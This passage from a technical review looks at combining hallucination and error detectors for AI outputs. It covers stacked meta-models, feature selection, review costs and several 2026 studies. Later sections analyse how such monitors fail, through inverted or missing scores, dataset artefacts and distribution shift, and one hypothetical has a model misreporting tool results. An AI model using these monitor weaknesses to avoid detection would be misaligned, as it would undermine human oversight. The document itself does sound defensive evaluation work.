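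However, the correlation of 0.77 doesn't show that the models share misconceptions, because all three errors on a question include the same outcome, which alone makes them correlated. Suppose half of the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters give random, unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and the variance of each forecast is 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. Even perfect forecasters would share errors on events that nobody could predict. Measuring shared mistakes would require calculating the correlation separately for questions that resolved as yes and as no, as with errors and correct outputs. The overlap that Tan and colleagues measured, between 5% and 29%, is better evidence about shared misconceptions.

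### Selecting detectors

The simplest way to choose detectors, keeping the few with the highest individual accuracy, fails when those detectors are near-copies. In the study of image captions, the four detectors with the highest AUROC are the four in the cluster. A team that kept only these would lose the gain from the three weaker detectors.

Choosing detectors for low correlation has the opposite problem, because it can favor detectors that contain no information about errors. A random number, for example, has an error correlation of zero with every detector and a total correlation of zero with any set of them. In the running example, an equal average of A and C has an AUROC of 0.84, and adding a random score of the same variance lowers it to 0.79. Learned weights would limit this drop, but training the meta-model to give the random score no weight would require labels.

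The choice of a second detector should take into account both its accuracy and its error correlation with the first, as in the earlier formula for the normal model. Suppose the existing detector has a separation of 1. A weak candidate with a separation of 0.3 and no error correlation adds 0.09 to the squared separation, while a strong candidate with a separation of 1 and an error correlation of 0.6 adds 0.25. The weak candidate raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.77 and the strong one raises it to 0.79, so the strong candidate is the better choice despite its correlated errors.

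Adding accuracy and independence into one score is unreliable. Zhang and Peng suggest averaging a set's precision, detection rate and independence score. In their example, a check with a precision of 15% and a detection rate of 29% gets 0.48, because a single check counts as fully independent. The harmonic mean of the same three values, which gives more weight to low values, is 0.27.

#### Greedy forward selection

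Greedy forward selection directly measures how much each candidate contributes. It starts with no detectors, adds the one that most improves the held-out AUROC, and repeats until no candidate helps. In the running example, it might choose A and then C. Adding B would then raise the AUROC by less than 0.01, and a team can decide whether that gain is worth having.

Once A is in the set, forward selection can find a score that has no signal of its own, such as the name-rarity score N from the earlier example. But it can miss two detectors that are useful only as a pair. Starting with all the detectors and removing them one at a time avoids this, but requires enough labels to fit a meta-model on all of them.

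Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, used forward selection on a very large pool. They train a separate probe for every layer and every attention head of a model that answers questions about images. An attention head is a small component that gathers information from earlier parts of the text or image. Llama-3.2-11B has 40 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,320 probes. The selection has four steps:

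1. Rank all probes by AUROC on one half of the validation data.
2. Keep the best 30 head probes and the best 10 layer probes.
3. Run forward selection on the other half, up to a maximum of 10 probes.
4. Combine the selected probes with logistic regression.

Ranking the probes first reduces the work, since selecting 10 probes from 40 takes at most 355 comparisons. Splitting the validation data in half helps protect against luck. The first dataset, CRAG-MM, has 3,874 questions, and a tenth of them are used for validation, so each half has about 194. Around a fifth of the answers are correct, which leaves roughly 40 correct answers in each half. With so few, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04, and the best of more than a thousand probes will usually owe its score partly to luck. The second half isn't used in the ranking, so it gives a less biased comparison, though forward selection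 can overfit that half too.

The next table compares the best single probe with the stacked selection. Each AUROC is an average over five runs.

| Dataset and model | Best head | Heads stacked | Best layer | Layers stacked | Both stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG-MM, Llama | 0.787 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| CRAG-MM, Qwen | 0.842 | 0.871 | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.874 |
| CRAG-MM, Pixtral | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
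| MMMU-Pro, Llama | 0.812 | 0.857 | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.854 |
| MMMU-Pro, Qwen | 0.749 | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.762 | 0.748 |
| MMMU-Pro, Pixtral | 0.737 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.826 | 0.802 |

Stacking improved the head probes in five of six cases, by 0.03 to 0.07. The layer probes were already good on their own and gained at most 0.025. A plain average of the selected probes came within 0.005 of the stack in every case, so learning the weights made almost no difference compared with weighting the probes equally.

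Selecting from both layer and head probes did worse than selecting from layers alone in four of six cases, though a perfect selection method should never do worse with more candidates. For Pixtral on MMMU-Pro, the mixed pool's results match those for heads alone to three decimals, so the selection apparently picked only heads, although layers did better on the test set. MMMU-Pro has 1,730 questions, so each validation half has fewer than 90, too few to choose reliably among 40 candidates.

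#### L1 penalties

An L1 penalty selects detectors and fits their weights in one step, which is faster than forward selection. However, when several detectors are nearly identical, which ones it selects can depend on a few labelled errors.

Resampling shows how much to trust the choice of detectors. The team draws new samples of the same size from the labelled outputs, repeats the selection on each, and counts how often each detector is selected. If C is selected in 98% of the samples, A in 55% and B in 50%, C is clearly useful, but the labelled outputs don't show whether A or B is better, so the team can choose the cheaper of the two.

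### Running costs

The amount of computation a detector adds depends on what it shares with other detectors. Once a team has sampled ten answers, it can calculate several agreement scores from them with almost no further computation, so removing one of these scores saves very little. The team therefore has to compare whole groups of detectors that rely on the same computation.

For example, Miyazato and colleagues report that the model takes 2.51 seconds to generate an answer. Extracting the internal signals during generation raises the time as follows.

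| Probes in use | Total time | Relative to no detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 s | 100% |
| Heads | 3.10 s | 123% |
| Layers | 4.62 s | 184% |
| Both | 5.22 s | 208% |

The probes and the meta-model take about a ten-thousandth of a second. Going from ten probes to five would save almost no time, but dropping all the layer probes would save more than two seconds per answer. Using both kinds takes the longest and was rarely the most accurate option.

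Whether a group is worth its price depends on how many more errors it catches at the same false alarm rate. Let π be the base rate, g the gain in detection rate, M the cost of a missed error and c the running cost per output. If reviewers catch every flagged error, the group pays for itself when

π · g · M > c

Suppose B raises the detection rate by one percentage point, 2% of answers contain errors, and the extra samples cost $0.002 per answer. B then catches one more error in every 5,000 answers, at a cost of $10 per additional error caught. That is cheap for a medical assistant but may be too much for a trivia game.

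A team can reduce this cost by running B only when it could change the decision. If A and C put 90% of answers far from the review threshold, B needs to run on only the remaining 10%, and the average cost per answer falls to $0.0002. This requires two meta-models, one for A and C and one for all three detectors. The team should train the second on answers where B will run, because the detectors may correlate differently on those answers than on the rest.

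## When stacking beats the best single detector

A stack needs labels and several detectors, so it has to beat two simpler alternatives: the best single detector, chosen on the same labelled outputs that train the meta-model, and a plain average of the scores, which has no weights to learn. None of the four studies below makes either comparison in this form. They report test results for single detectors, so a reader can pick the best one only after seeing those results.

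Picking the best single detector after seeing the test results makes this benchmark slightly too strong. Suppose ten detectors are equally good and a test measures each AUROC with a standard error of 0.02. If the ten sampling errors were independent, the highest score would be about 0.03 too high on average. The overestimate is smaller in practice because the sampling errors of detectors tested on the same outputs tend to be positively correlated. Still, a stack that scores 0.01 below the best detector on the test may match the one a team would have chosen in advance.

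### Tuned weights for question answering

Bouchard and Chauhan tested a simple learned combination, a weighted average. They put 1,000 questions from each of six question sets to Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5. For Gemini they had ten detectors: two judges, two token-probability scores, and six agreement scores all computed from the same 15 extra answers. They had eight for GPT-3.5 because it provided no token probabilities.

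The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. A search program tries many sets of weights and keeps the set with the highest AUROC, or the weights and threshold with the highest F1. In each round of five-fold cross-validation, the weights are tuned on 800 labelled answers and tested on the other 200. The F1 scores for Gemini's answers were as follows.

| Question set | Best agreement score | Best token-probability score | Best judge | Weighted average |
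|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (multiple choice) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC (multiple choice) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| NQ-Open (facts) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| PopQA (facts) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

F1 here treats correct answers as the positive class, so it is high whenever most answers are right. A detector that accepted every answer would score 0.82 on SVAMP, where Gemini got 70% right, and 0.44 on NQ-Open, where it got 28% right.

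The weighted average beat the best single detector on one of the six sets, tied on two and lost on three. By AUROC, it came first or second on four. Bouchard and Chauhan conclude that the weighted average typically surpasses its components, which is true of most components but not of the best one. They give no confidence intervals, so differences of 0.01 mean little.

The weighted average may still be safer for a team that doesn't know which detector suits its questions. The lowest token probability did very well on NQ-Open but ranked near the bottom on GSM8K. But with 800 labels, a team could also have identified a good single detector for each dataset.

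Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression but left it out of their results because most of the single detectors outperformed it. The threshold may have caused the poor performance. On NQ-Open, a logistic model that treats answers as correct only above a probability of 0.5 would accept few of them, which lowers F1 even if the ranking is good. Bouchard and Chauhan don't report which measure they used for this comparison. A shortage of labels is unlikely to be the cause, since 800 training answers on SVAMP contain about 240 errors, or 24 for each of ten weights.

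Both models are several generations old and performed poorly as judges, so the weighted average had little useful evidence from outside the answering model. A stronger judge would improve the stack but might also become the best single detector, so it could change the result in either direction.

### Why unanimous answers defeat semantic entropy

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, September 2026) combines agreement among samples with token probabilities because the two signals fail on different errors. Semantic entropy measures agreement as −Σ p log p over groups of answers with the same meaning. If all ten sampled answers fall into one group, p = 1 and the entropy is 0 whether the answers are right or wrong, so no entropy threshold can separate the two cases.

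These zeros put a ceiling on the AUROC. An error with a score of zero can at best tie with a correct output, and a tie counts as half. If a share f of the errors score zero, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − f/2

Across the seven datasets that Pawar and colleagues tested, f ranged from 39% on ambiguous factual questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts, so the ceilings are 0.81 and 0.51. With GPT-4.1-mini as the answering model, semantic entropy reached 0.63 on the questions and 0.50 on the summaries.

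The researchers' grouping method probably contributes to the zeros. They convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and group answers whose lists are similar enough, so two summaries that differ in a single figure can end up in the same group. A graded version of the score uses the similarities directly, without forming groups. On financial summaries by GPT-5.4, it reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.49 for semantic entropy.

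Token probabilities can still vary when the answers all have the same meaning. Among unanimous answers, the median token uncertainty was higher for errors than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the unanimous errors had lower token uncertainty than the median unanimous correct answer, compared with 50% for a detector no better than chance.

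### A stacked classifier against a gated cascade

Pawar and colleagues compare two trained ways to combine the signals. The gated cascade uses only the agreement score if the answers fall into two or more groups, and a logistic regression on 14 token measurements if they form a single group. The stacked classifier uses both kinds of signal for every answer, compressing them to at most 15 numbers and fitting a logistic regression with an L2 penalty. Many of its inputs are raw measurements, such as the length of the answer, rather than finished detector scores.

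They also test two fixed formulas. TopK adds the average entropy over the most likely next tokens to the variation in confidence across samples. CoCoA multiplies the token-based uncertainty of an answer by its average dissimilarity to the other samples. CoCoA combines both kinds of signal without learned weights, so it is the closest method to a plain average in these four studies.

The seven datasets each have 30 to 200 questions labelled by GPT-4.1, so cross-validation leaves 24 to 160 for training. Even the largest training set has at most 80 examples of the rarer class, or about five for each of the 15 inputs. Four models answered the questions, and 26 combinations of model and dataset could be tested.

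The stacked classifier led or tied for the lead in 11 of the 26 combinations and came within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20. These counts favour it somewhat, because the researchers counted whichever of its three versions did best on the test, while a team has to choose one in advance. The following averages of the published AUROCs cover the 23 text-only combinations and use a single version of each method, the one with the highest average.

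| Method | Trained on labels | All 23 combinations | Without SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked classifier | yes | 0.637 | 0.623 |
| CoCoA | no | 0.624 | 0.626 |
| TopK | no | 0.609 | 0.615 |
| Gated cascade | yes | 0.568 | 0.546 |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.532 | 0.539 |

The stack's lead over CoCoA is 0.013, and it disappears without SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. On SQuAD, response length was the most informative feature. The right answer is a short extract from a passage, so a long response suggests an error. Much of the stack's gain there may come from this feature rather than from combining detectors. The researchers didn't test length as a detector on its own, and the pattern may not hold for other tasks.

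The gated cascade did worse than both fixed formulas. One likely reason is that it ranks scores from two different scales together, an entropy from the agreement branch and a probability from the token branch. For example, nine matching answers and one different answer have an ordinary semantic entropy of 0.33, so the cascade would rank that case as less risky than a unanimous answer with an estimated risk of 0.40. The cascade also ignores the token measurements whenever the samples disagree.

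Most differences on single datasets are uncertain. For finance and law questions answered by GPT-4.1-mini, the best stack scored 0.746 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.82) and TopK scored 0.735 (0.66 to 0.81). The clearest gain was on SQuAD, where the stack scored 0.760 (0.68 to 0.83) and the best method without training labels scored 0.567 (0.48 to 0.65). On ambiguous questions, the stack scored 0.559, below CoCoA's 0.673, but the intervals overlapped.

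The results were also unstable across runs of the same model. When GPT-4.1-mini generated new answers, TopK's AUROC on financial summaries fell from 0.61 to 0.31, and one version of the stack fell from 0.74 to 0.64 on the finance and law questions. Pawar and colleagues also report detection rates at false alarm rates as low as 1%, but each test fold has at most 40 questions, so a 1% limit allows no false alarms.

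GPT-5.4, the newest answering model in the study, is older than the current flagship models. Its interface returned only one candidate per token, so entropy could not be measured, and methods that use no training labels led or tied for the lead on six of seven datasets. The stack may have scored lower because it lacked these inputs. On the finance and law questions, the average stack score for GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0.634 with one candidate per token to 0.741 with three.

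### Which moderation decisions to send to people

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) applies a meta-model to content moderation. A language model decides whether a text or video belongs to a category such as hate or violence, and the meta-model estimates whether the decision is right. Doubtful decisions go to a human reviewer.

The language model answers with one digit, which stands for "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" or "unclear definition". The meta-model uses the probabilities of these digits, the language model's stated confidence, and whether it chose one of the two inconclusive answers. Letting the models reason before answering made them more confident and worsened their calibration, so the results are for direct answers.

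The meta-model is a ridge regression, a linear regression with an L2 penalty, followed by a calibration step. The first dataset has 1,680 English texts with several labels each, which gave about 3,500 training examples and 900 test examples, 150 of them errors. The second has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, which gave about 800 training and 300 test examples, 45 of them errors.

The single detectors were the probability of the likeliest digit, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the entropy. The table shows the AUROC of the best single detector and of the meta-model.

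| Moderating model | Text: best single | Text: meta-model | Video: best single | Video: meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.625 | 0.664 |
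| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 0.748 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | – | – | 0.708 | 0.707 |

On text, the meta-model did better for all seven models. Bachar and colleagues don't give confidence intervals, but with 150 errors, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02. If the two results on the same test set correlate at 0.8, a gain has to exceed roughly 0.025 to be distinguishable from chance, and four of the seven gains do. On video, the meta-model did better for three models and worse for six. With only 45 errors, the standard error is about 0.04, so even the largest drop, 0.07, could be partly due to chance.

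All nine moderating models date from 2024 or 2025. The comparison is also narrow, because the three single detectors are functions of the same few probabilities and have almost identical AUROCs. Bachar and colleagues didn't test stated confidence or the inconclusive answers as single detectors. The gains show that these inputs add information beyond the probabilities, but one of them alone might have matched the whole meta-model.

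### Costs of review

Bachar and colleagues report large savings from the meta-model. For GPT-4o mini on text, the expected cost fell from $132 with the best single detector to $38, while releasing every decision without review would cost $127. Their formula is

cost = M × missed errors + R × needless reviews + (R − M) × caught errors

where M is the cost of a missed error and R, set at about 0.64M, is the cost of a review. The last term counts the benefit of a caught error twice. Once a reviewer catches an error, it no longer appears among the missed errors, which already saves M. The formula then subtracts M again.

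Their F1 scores and review counts let us recalculate the cost for GPT-4o mini. The full cost below is M for every missed error plus R for every review, in units of M.

| | Missed errors | Reviews | Reported cost | Full cost, R = 0.64M | Full cost, R = 0.1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 150 | 0 | $127 | 150 | 150 |
| Best single detector | 33 | 331 | $132 | 245 | 66 |
| Meta-model | 45 | 148 | $38 | 140 | 60 |

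The meta-model still costs 43% less than the single detector, but only 7% less than no review. At R = 0.64M, reviewing lowers the total cost only if more than 64% of the reviewed decisions are wrong. The meta-model exceeded 64% for two of the seven models on text and none of the nine on video. A stricter threshold could improve its results, because the researchers tuned the thresholds to their own formula, under which a review is worthwhile when the risk of error exceeds 32%. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a review, both detectors cost less than half as much as no review, and the meta-model costs only slightly less than the single detector.

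### The null result in PARALLAX

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that stacking didn't help on the datasets they consider meaningful. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets and stacked four of them for Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024. All four read the model's internal states:

- The perturbation probe learns to distinguish an answer from a deliberately corrupted version of it.
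- The entropy probe predicts semantic entropy from a single answer.
- DRIFT uses the changes in the internal states between four upper layers.
- The answer-expectation probe compares the states just before and just after the answer.

A logistic regression combined the four scores, with nested five-fold cross-validation used to choose the penalty strength. TruthfulQA has 1,634 examples, and the other datasets have about 500 each.

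Four of the datasets place both a correct and a wrong answer in the prompt, so a detector can succeed by recognising wording without detecting errors. To measure this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a detector that only compares the words of the wrong answer with those of the reference answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a set of general questions, without access to the model.

The table's third column shows their chosen benchmark, the best detector they considered free of such artefacts. The fourth shows the best of the stack's four inputs, according to their other results.

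| Dataset | Word comparison | Their benchmark | Best of the four inputs | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.963 | 1.00 | 0.994 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.548 | 1.00 | 0.979 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.530 | 0.97 | 0.510 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.698 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.509 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.915 | 0.966 | 0.956 |

The stack did worse than the best of its own inputs on all six datasets. On HaluBench it beat DRIFT by 0.041, but the answer-expectation probe alone did slightly better. On TruthfulQA and RAGTruth, the stack did worse than the benchmark. Its apparent gain of 0.43 on MedHallu, a set of medical questions, is an artefact, because the answer-expectation probe is one of its inputs and can exploit the answers in the prompt, scoring 1.00 by itself.

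### Testing the noise-amplification explanation

Random error in the weights is far too small to explain the stack's loss on TruthfulQA, though Hussain and Kantarcioglu suggest that logistic regression amplifies the noise of individual detectors when they are weak. With 80% of the examples used for training, each weight has a standard error of about 0.055. DRIFT's AUROC of 0.729 corresponds to a separation of 0.86. In the normal model with independent detectors, weight errors of this size would lower the AUROC by only about 0.001 even if the other three detectors were pure noise, whereas the stack lost 0.031.

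Small samples are a better explanation for the loss on RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to supplied documents. The standard error of a weight is about 0.11 and the best detector's separation is only 0.25, so the same calculation gives an expected loss of about 0.02. The observed loss was 0.062, but an AUROC near chance on 500 examples has a standard error of about 0.03. There may also have been no signal to lose, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu found no method significantly better than chance on this dataset. The highest of several chance results is usually above 0.5, so a stack at 0.509 would look like a decline from the best detector.

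Shared inputs can explain why a stack does no better than its best detector, but not why it does worse. On TruthfulQA, the answer-expectation probe has a separation of 0.58, which is 0.68 times DRIFT's. If the noise in the two scores has a correlation of exactly 0.68, which is plausible for detectors that read the same internal states, the best weight for the probe is zero and the stack performs the same as DRIFT. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't report the correlations.

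The result on the legal dataset is the hardest to explain by noise amplification. One input has an AUROC of 0.97 there, yet the stack scored 0.51. The training data contains about 127 examples of the rarer class, or 32 per weight, which is plenty for a logistic regression to learn to rely mostly on such a strong input. More likely, the stack received different scores from those in the main results, or the evaluation contains a mistake.

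Other figures in *PARALLAX* conflict. DRIFT scores 0.73 on TruthfulQA in the main results and 0.60 in a later test that trains and evaluates it on the same dataset. On MedHallu, it scores 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. These discrepancies are larger than the stack's losses, so the study is weak evidence that stacking harms detection, although it is strong evidence that stacks can exploit artefacts.

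### What separates the gains from the nulls

The table compares each stack with the best simpler method in hindsight. For Pawar and colleagues, the simpler methods include CoCoA.

| Study | Training labels per test | Stack better |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchard and Chauhan | 800 | 1 of 6 |
| Pawar and colleagues, text only | 24 to 160 | 10 of 23 |
| Bachar and colleagues, text | about 3,500 | 7 of 7 |
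| Bachar and colleagues, video | about 800 | 3 of 9 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | about 400 to 1,300 | 0 of 6 |

The studies differ in their tasks, models, detectors and measures, so any explanation of this pattern is inference. The best-supported explanation is that a stack gains when it has information that the single detectors lack. In moderation, that information was the model's stated confidence and its inconclusive answers. On SQuAD, it was largely the length of the response. The speech-recognition stack described earlier also gained, and it combined a text detector with one that reads internal states. By contrast, the four detectors in *PARALLAX* read the same internal states, and six of Bouchard and Chauhan's ten used the same sampled answers. None of the four studies measured error correlations, which would test this explanation directly.

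A strong single detector also leaves less room for improvement. On moderated text, the meta-model gained 0.04 to 0.10 for the four models whose best single detector scored below 0.86, and about 0.02 or less for the three whose best scored 0.90 or above. The video results don't follow this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's best detector scored only 0.75, and the meta-model did worse.

The effect of having more labels is less certain. The only study with consistent gains had by far the most training data, and its results became mixed when it moved from text to video, where it had 800 examples. But that move also changed the task, the languages and the quality of the probabilities. A shortage of labels probably explains the worst results of Pawar and colleagues, such as a stack with an AUROC of 0.47 on ambiguous questions, but not the loss on TruthfulQA, which had about 1,300 training examples.

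Some conclusions depend more on which single detectors stacking is compared against than on the choice of meta-model. The gain on HaluBench becomes a loss once the answer-expectation probe is included as a single detector, and the moderation gains might shrink if stated confidence were included. The missing comparison with a plain average also matters, because the stacked probes of Miyazato and colleagues did almost no better than an average of the same probes. But Karne's averages of safety monitors rarely beat the best monitor, so a plain average isn't a safe substitute when the detectors differ widely in quality.

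## What happens when conditions change or a detector fails

Most of the results so far come from tests on data similar to the training data. After deployment, the AI system, its users and the detectors all change, while the meta-model's weights stay fixed. Four kinds of change can make those weights or the resulting risk estimates wrong, and some require far more new labels to correct for than others.

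### Four changes and their repairs

A change in the base rate is the easiest to correct for. Suppose 2% of outputs were errors when developers fitted the meta-model and 6% are now, but the distribution of scores is unchanged among errors and among correct outputs. Only the intercept then needs correcting, as with oversampled errors. Adding ln[(0.06/0.94)/(0.02/0.98)], or 1.14, to the intercept raises a predicted risk of 0.10 to 0.26.

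The developers still need labels to learn the new base rate, because they can't distinguish a changed base rate from a faulty detector using unlabelled scores alone. If 2% of outputs are errors, a detector that flags 70% of errors and 5% of correct outputs flags 6.3% of all outputs. If the flagged share rises to 8.9%, the base rate may have tripled to 6%, or the false alarm rate may have risen from 5% to 7.7%.

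A detector's scores can shift when its maker updates the underlying model. If every score rises by the same amount, the log-odds also rise by a constant amount, and a new intercept corrects them. The developers can make this correction without labels if they can run the old and new versions on the same saved outputs and rescale the new scores to match the old ones. But if the update also makes the detector more or less accurate, its weight is wrong, and the developers need labels to refit it.

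If the correlation between detectors changes, the best weights change too, even if each detector is as accurate as before. Recalibration can make the predicted risks match the observed error rates again, but it leaves the outputs in the same order. Improving the order requires new weights and therefore new labels.

Error types missing from the training labels are the hardest to deal with. Suppose detector D checks whether an answer misreports the result of a software tool, and the training labels include no such errors. The meta-model gives D a weight near zero, so if the language model later starts misreporting results, D's high scores barely raise the meta-model's risk estimate. Recalibration can't restore D's weight, and labelling randomly chosen outputs is a slow way to find the new errors. If they make up 0.2% of outputs, a random sample of 500 has a 37% chance of containing none.

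### Large opposite weights

Collinear detectors make some of these changes much more harmful. Without a penalty on its weights, the meta-model can give two such detectors large weights of opposite sign, such as +3 for A and −2 for B. With an intercept of −3, an answer that scores one standard deviation above average on both has log-odds of −3 + 3 − 2 = −2, or a risk of 0.12. Weights of 0.5 each give the same risk for this answer. The two meta-models give different risks if one detector's score shifts by half a standard deviation.

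| Shift | Risk with weights +3 and −2 | Risk with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| A rises by 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| B rises by 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Both rise by 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A change in correlation can do as much damage, as in the earlier example of A − 0.8N. In the normal model, +3 and −2 are the best weights for two detectors with separations of 1.1 and 0.85 and an error correlation of 0.95. The next table shows the AUROC if the correlation falls to 0.5.

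| Combination | Correlation 0.95 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights +3 and −2 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Equal average | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Refitted weights | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Among correct outputs, the variance of 3A − 2B is 13 − 12r, which rises from 1.6 to 7. A threshold that gave a 1% false alarm rate before the change now gives 13%. Recalibration would correct the risks by multiplying the log-odds by 0.23, but the AUROC would stay at 0.67. The equal average is worse before the change but much better after it, which is a reason to use an L2 penalty or non-negative weights even when they slightly lower the test score.

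### QUORUM on new images

Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, report in unusual detail what went wrong with QUORUM, a stack they had built and deployed. QUORUM detects AI-generated images rather than errors by an AI system, but its meta-model faces the same problems. The meta-model, made of 100 small boosted trees, combines five scores from three detectors. Nonescape and a Swin image classifier give one score each, and AIDE gives three because the researchers run three versions of it trained on different data.

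The researchers had fitted the meta-model to a dataset of 67,231 images, which no longer exists. They tested it on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 faces generated by StyleGAN, an image generator from 2019. They also refitted it to the faces by cross-validation.

| Method | Uses labels from the faces | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | no | 0.9961 | 94.7% |
| Average of the five scores | no | 0.9913 | 87.1% |
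| QUORUM as deployed | no | 0.9896 | 94.7% |
| Best single score, calibrated | yes | 0.9960 | 96.6% |
| Boosted trees, refitted | yes | 0.9985 | 98.1% |
| Logistic regression, refitted | yes | 0.9989 | 98.2% |

Without labels from the face images, the stack ranked images no better than a plain average and worse than its best input. When refitted with those labels, the trees beat the calibrated single score by 0.0025 (95% interval 0.0014 to 0.0038). Singh and colleagues had first concluded that a calibrated single detector beats stacking, but they had calibrated the detector on the face images and compared it with a stack fitted on other data. They withdrew the claim after giving both methods the same labels.

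On a second test set of 80 screenshots, 30 of them AI-generated, QUORUM's AUROC was 0.41 (0.27 to 0.55), and the score that had done best on the faces fell to 0.46. None of the five scores was clearly better than chance. If the detectors have no signal on such images, new weights can't help, and the team needs different detectors. The sample is too small to tell whether the stack lost more than its best input did.

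Differences in JPEG compression may be another, simpler cause of the fall. In the 250 images of each class that the researchers checked, all the photographs used one compression setting and all the generated faces used another. A detector could therefore do well on the faces by recognising compression, a clue missing from the screenshots. Singh and colleagues haven't tested this by compressing both classes in the same way and scoring them again.

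QUORUM and the best single score are equally accurate on the faces, but QUORUM's false alarm rate is 6.6%, compared with 0.7% for the single score. At a base rate of 1%, only 13% of QUORUM's flags would be correct, against 57% of the single score's. Much of this gap comes from the threshold, which Singh and colleagues left at 0.5. QUORUM's training set was nearly balanced, so at a base rate of 1% its log-odds are too high by about 4.6 (ln 99), and a predicted risk of 0.50 corresponds to an actual risk of 0.01.

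### Inverted and missing scores

Singh and colleagues also list eleven software defects that raised no error message. The Swin classifier, for example, lists its two classes in the opposite order from the other detectors, so code that read the second class as "generated" inverted its score. An unconstrained meta-model learns a negative weight for the classifier if the score is inverted in both training and use, but the inversion does damage if it is present in only one. In the earlier worked case, inverting judge C after training would swap the risks of 0.65 and 0.11. The researchers fix this by looking up the class by name and returning no score if the name is absent.

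Another software fault turned every score from all three versions of AIDE into an invalid number on Apple computers. QUORUM then based its verdict on two scores but presented it as based on five, and the same document received risks of 1.00 and 0.02 on different runs. In an older version, detectors that couldn't read a file returned 0, which the meta-model treated as strong evidence of a real photograph.

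The researchers replaced these zeros with an explicit missing value. At each split, boosted trees send examples with a missing value down a default branch, but they can learn a sensible default only if the training data has missing values, and QUORUM's had none. When all five inputs were missing, the meta-model returned 0.9995, as extreme as the 0.0006 it returned for five zeros.

No detector failed on any of the 2,080 test images, so the researchers constructed 14 unusual files. Two of them caused partial failures.

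| Image size in pixels | Working scores | QUORUM's risk | Average of working scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.02 | 0.9985 | 0.02 |
| 4096 × 3 | 0.28 and 0.22 | 0.9991 | 0.25 |

Every working detector scored the image as real, but QUORUM classified it as fake with near certainty. Singh and colleagues propose requiring scores from at least two different architectures. Under this rule, the system gives no verdict on the first image and can average the two working scores on the second. The rule prevents both failures without retraining, although the researchers devised it after seeing these two cases.

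Deleting scores at random understates the problem because real failures aren't independent. With a quarter of the scores missing at random, the refitted trees reached an AUROC of 0.958, or 0.983 when the researchers replaced each missing score with that detector's mean. When they trained the trees with the same share of scores missing, the choice of substitute hardly mattered. But the three versions of AIDE share their image preparation, so they failed together on both images in the table and couldn't back each other up. The extra versions didn't improve accuracy on the faces either, since removing two of them from the refitted stack left its AUROC there unchanged.

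Substituting the mean is also unsafe when weights are large and opposite in sign. In the example with weights of +3 and −2, replacing A's score of 1 with its mean of 0 leaves only B's negative contribution, and the risk falls from 0.12 to 0.007.

### The case for fixed rules

Sentinel, a monitor for robots presented in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), combines two detectors with the "any" rule rather than learned weights. The robot's control model plans 16 steps, carries out only the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. The first detector, STAC, adds up how much the overlapping parts disagree over time and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95% of successful runs stay below. The second is a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress.

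Agia and colleagues give three reasons for the "any" rule. First, they want to detect unseen failures, and weights that are best for one set of failures may do badly on others. Second, the rule is easy to interpret, because its false alarm rate is low whenever both detectors' rates are low, and an operator can see which detector raised the alarm. Third, STAC responds quickly while GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average, and under this rule neither has to wait for the other. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents the same design and argues more generally for assigning specialised detectors to different kinds of failure.

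The next table gives the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate. In the simulated tasks, robots close a box or cover an object with a cloth. The last row is from 20 runs with a real robot.

| Test | STAC | Video | Either |
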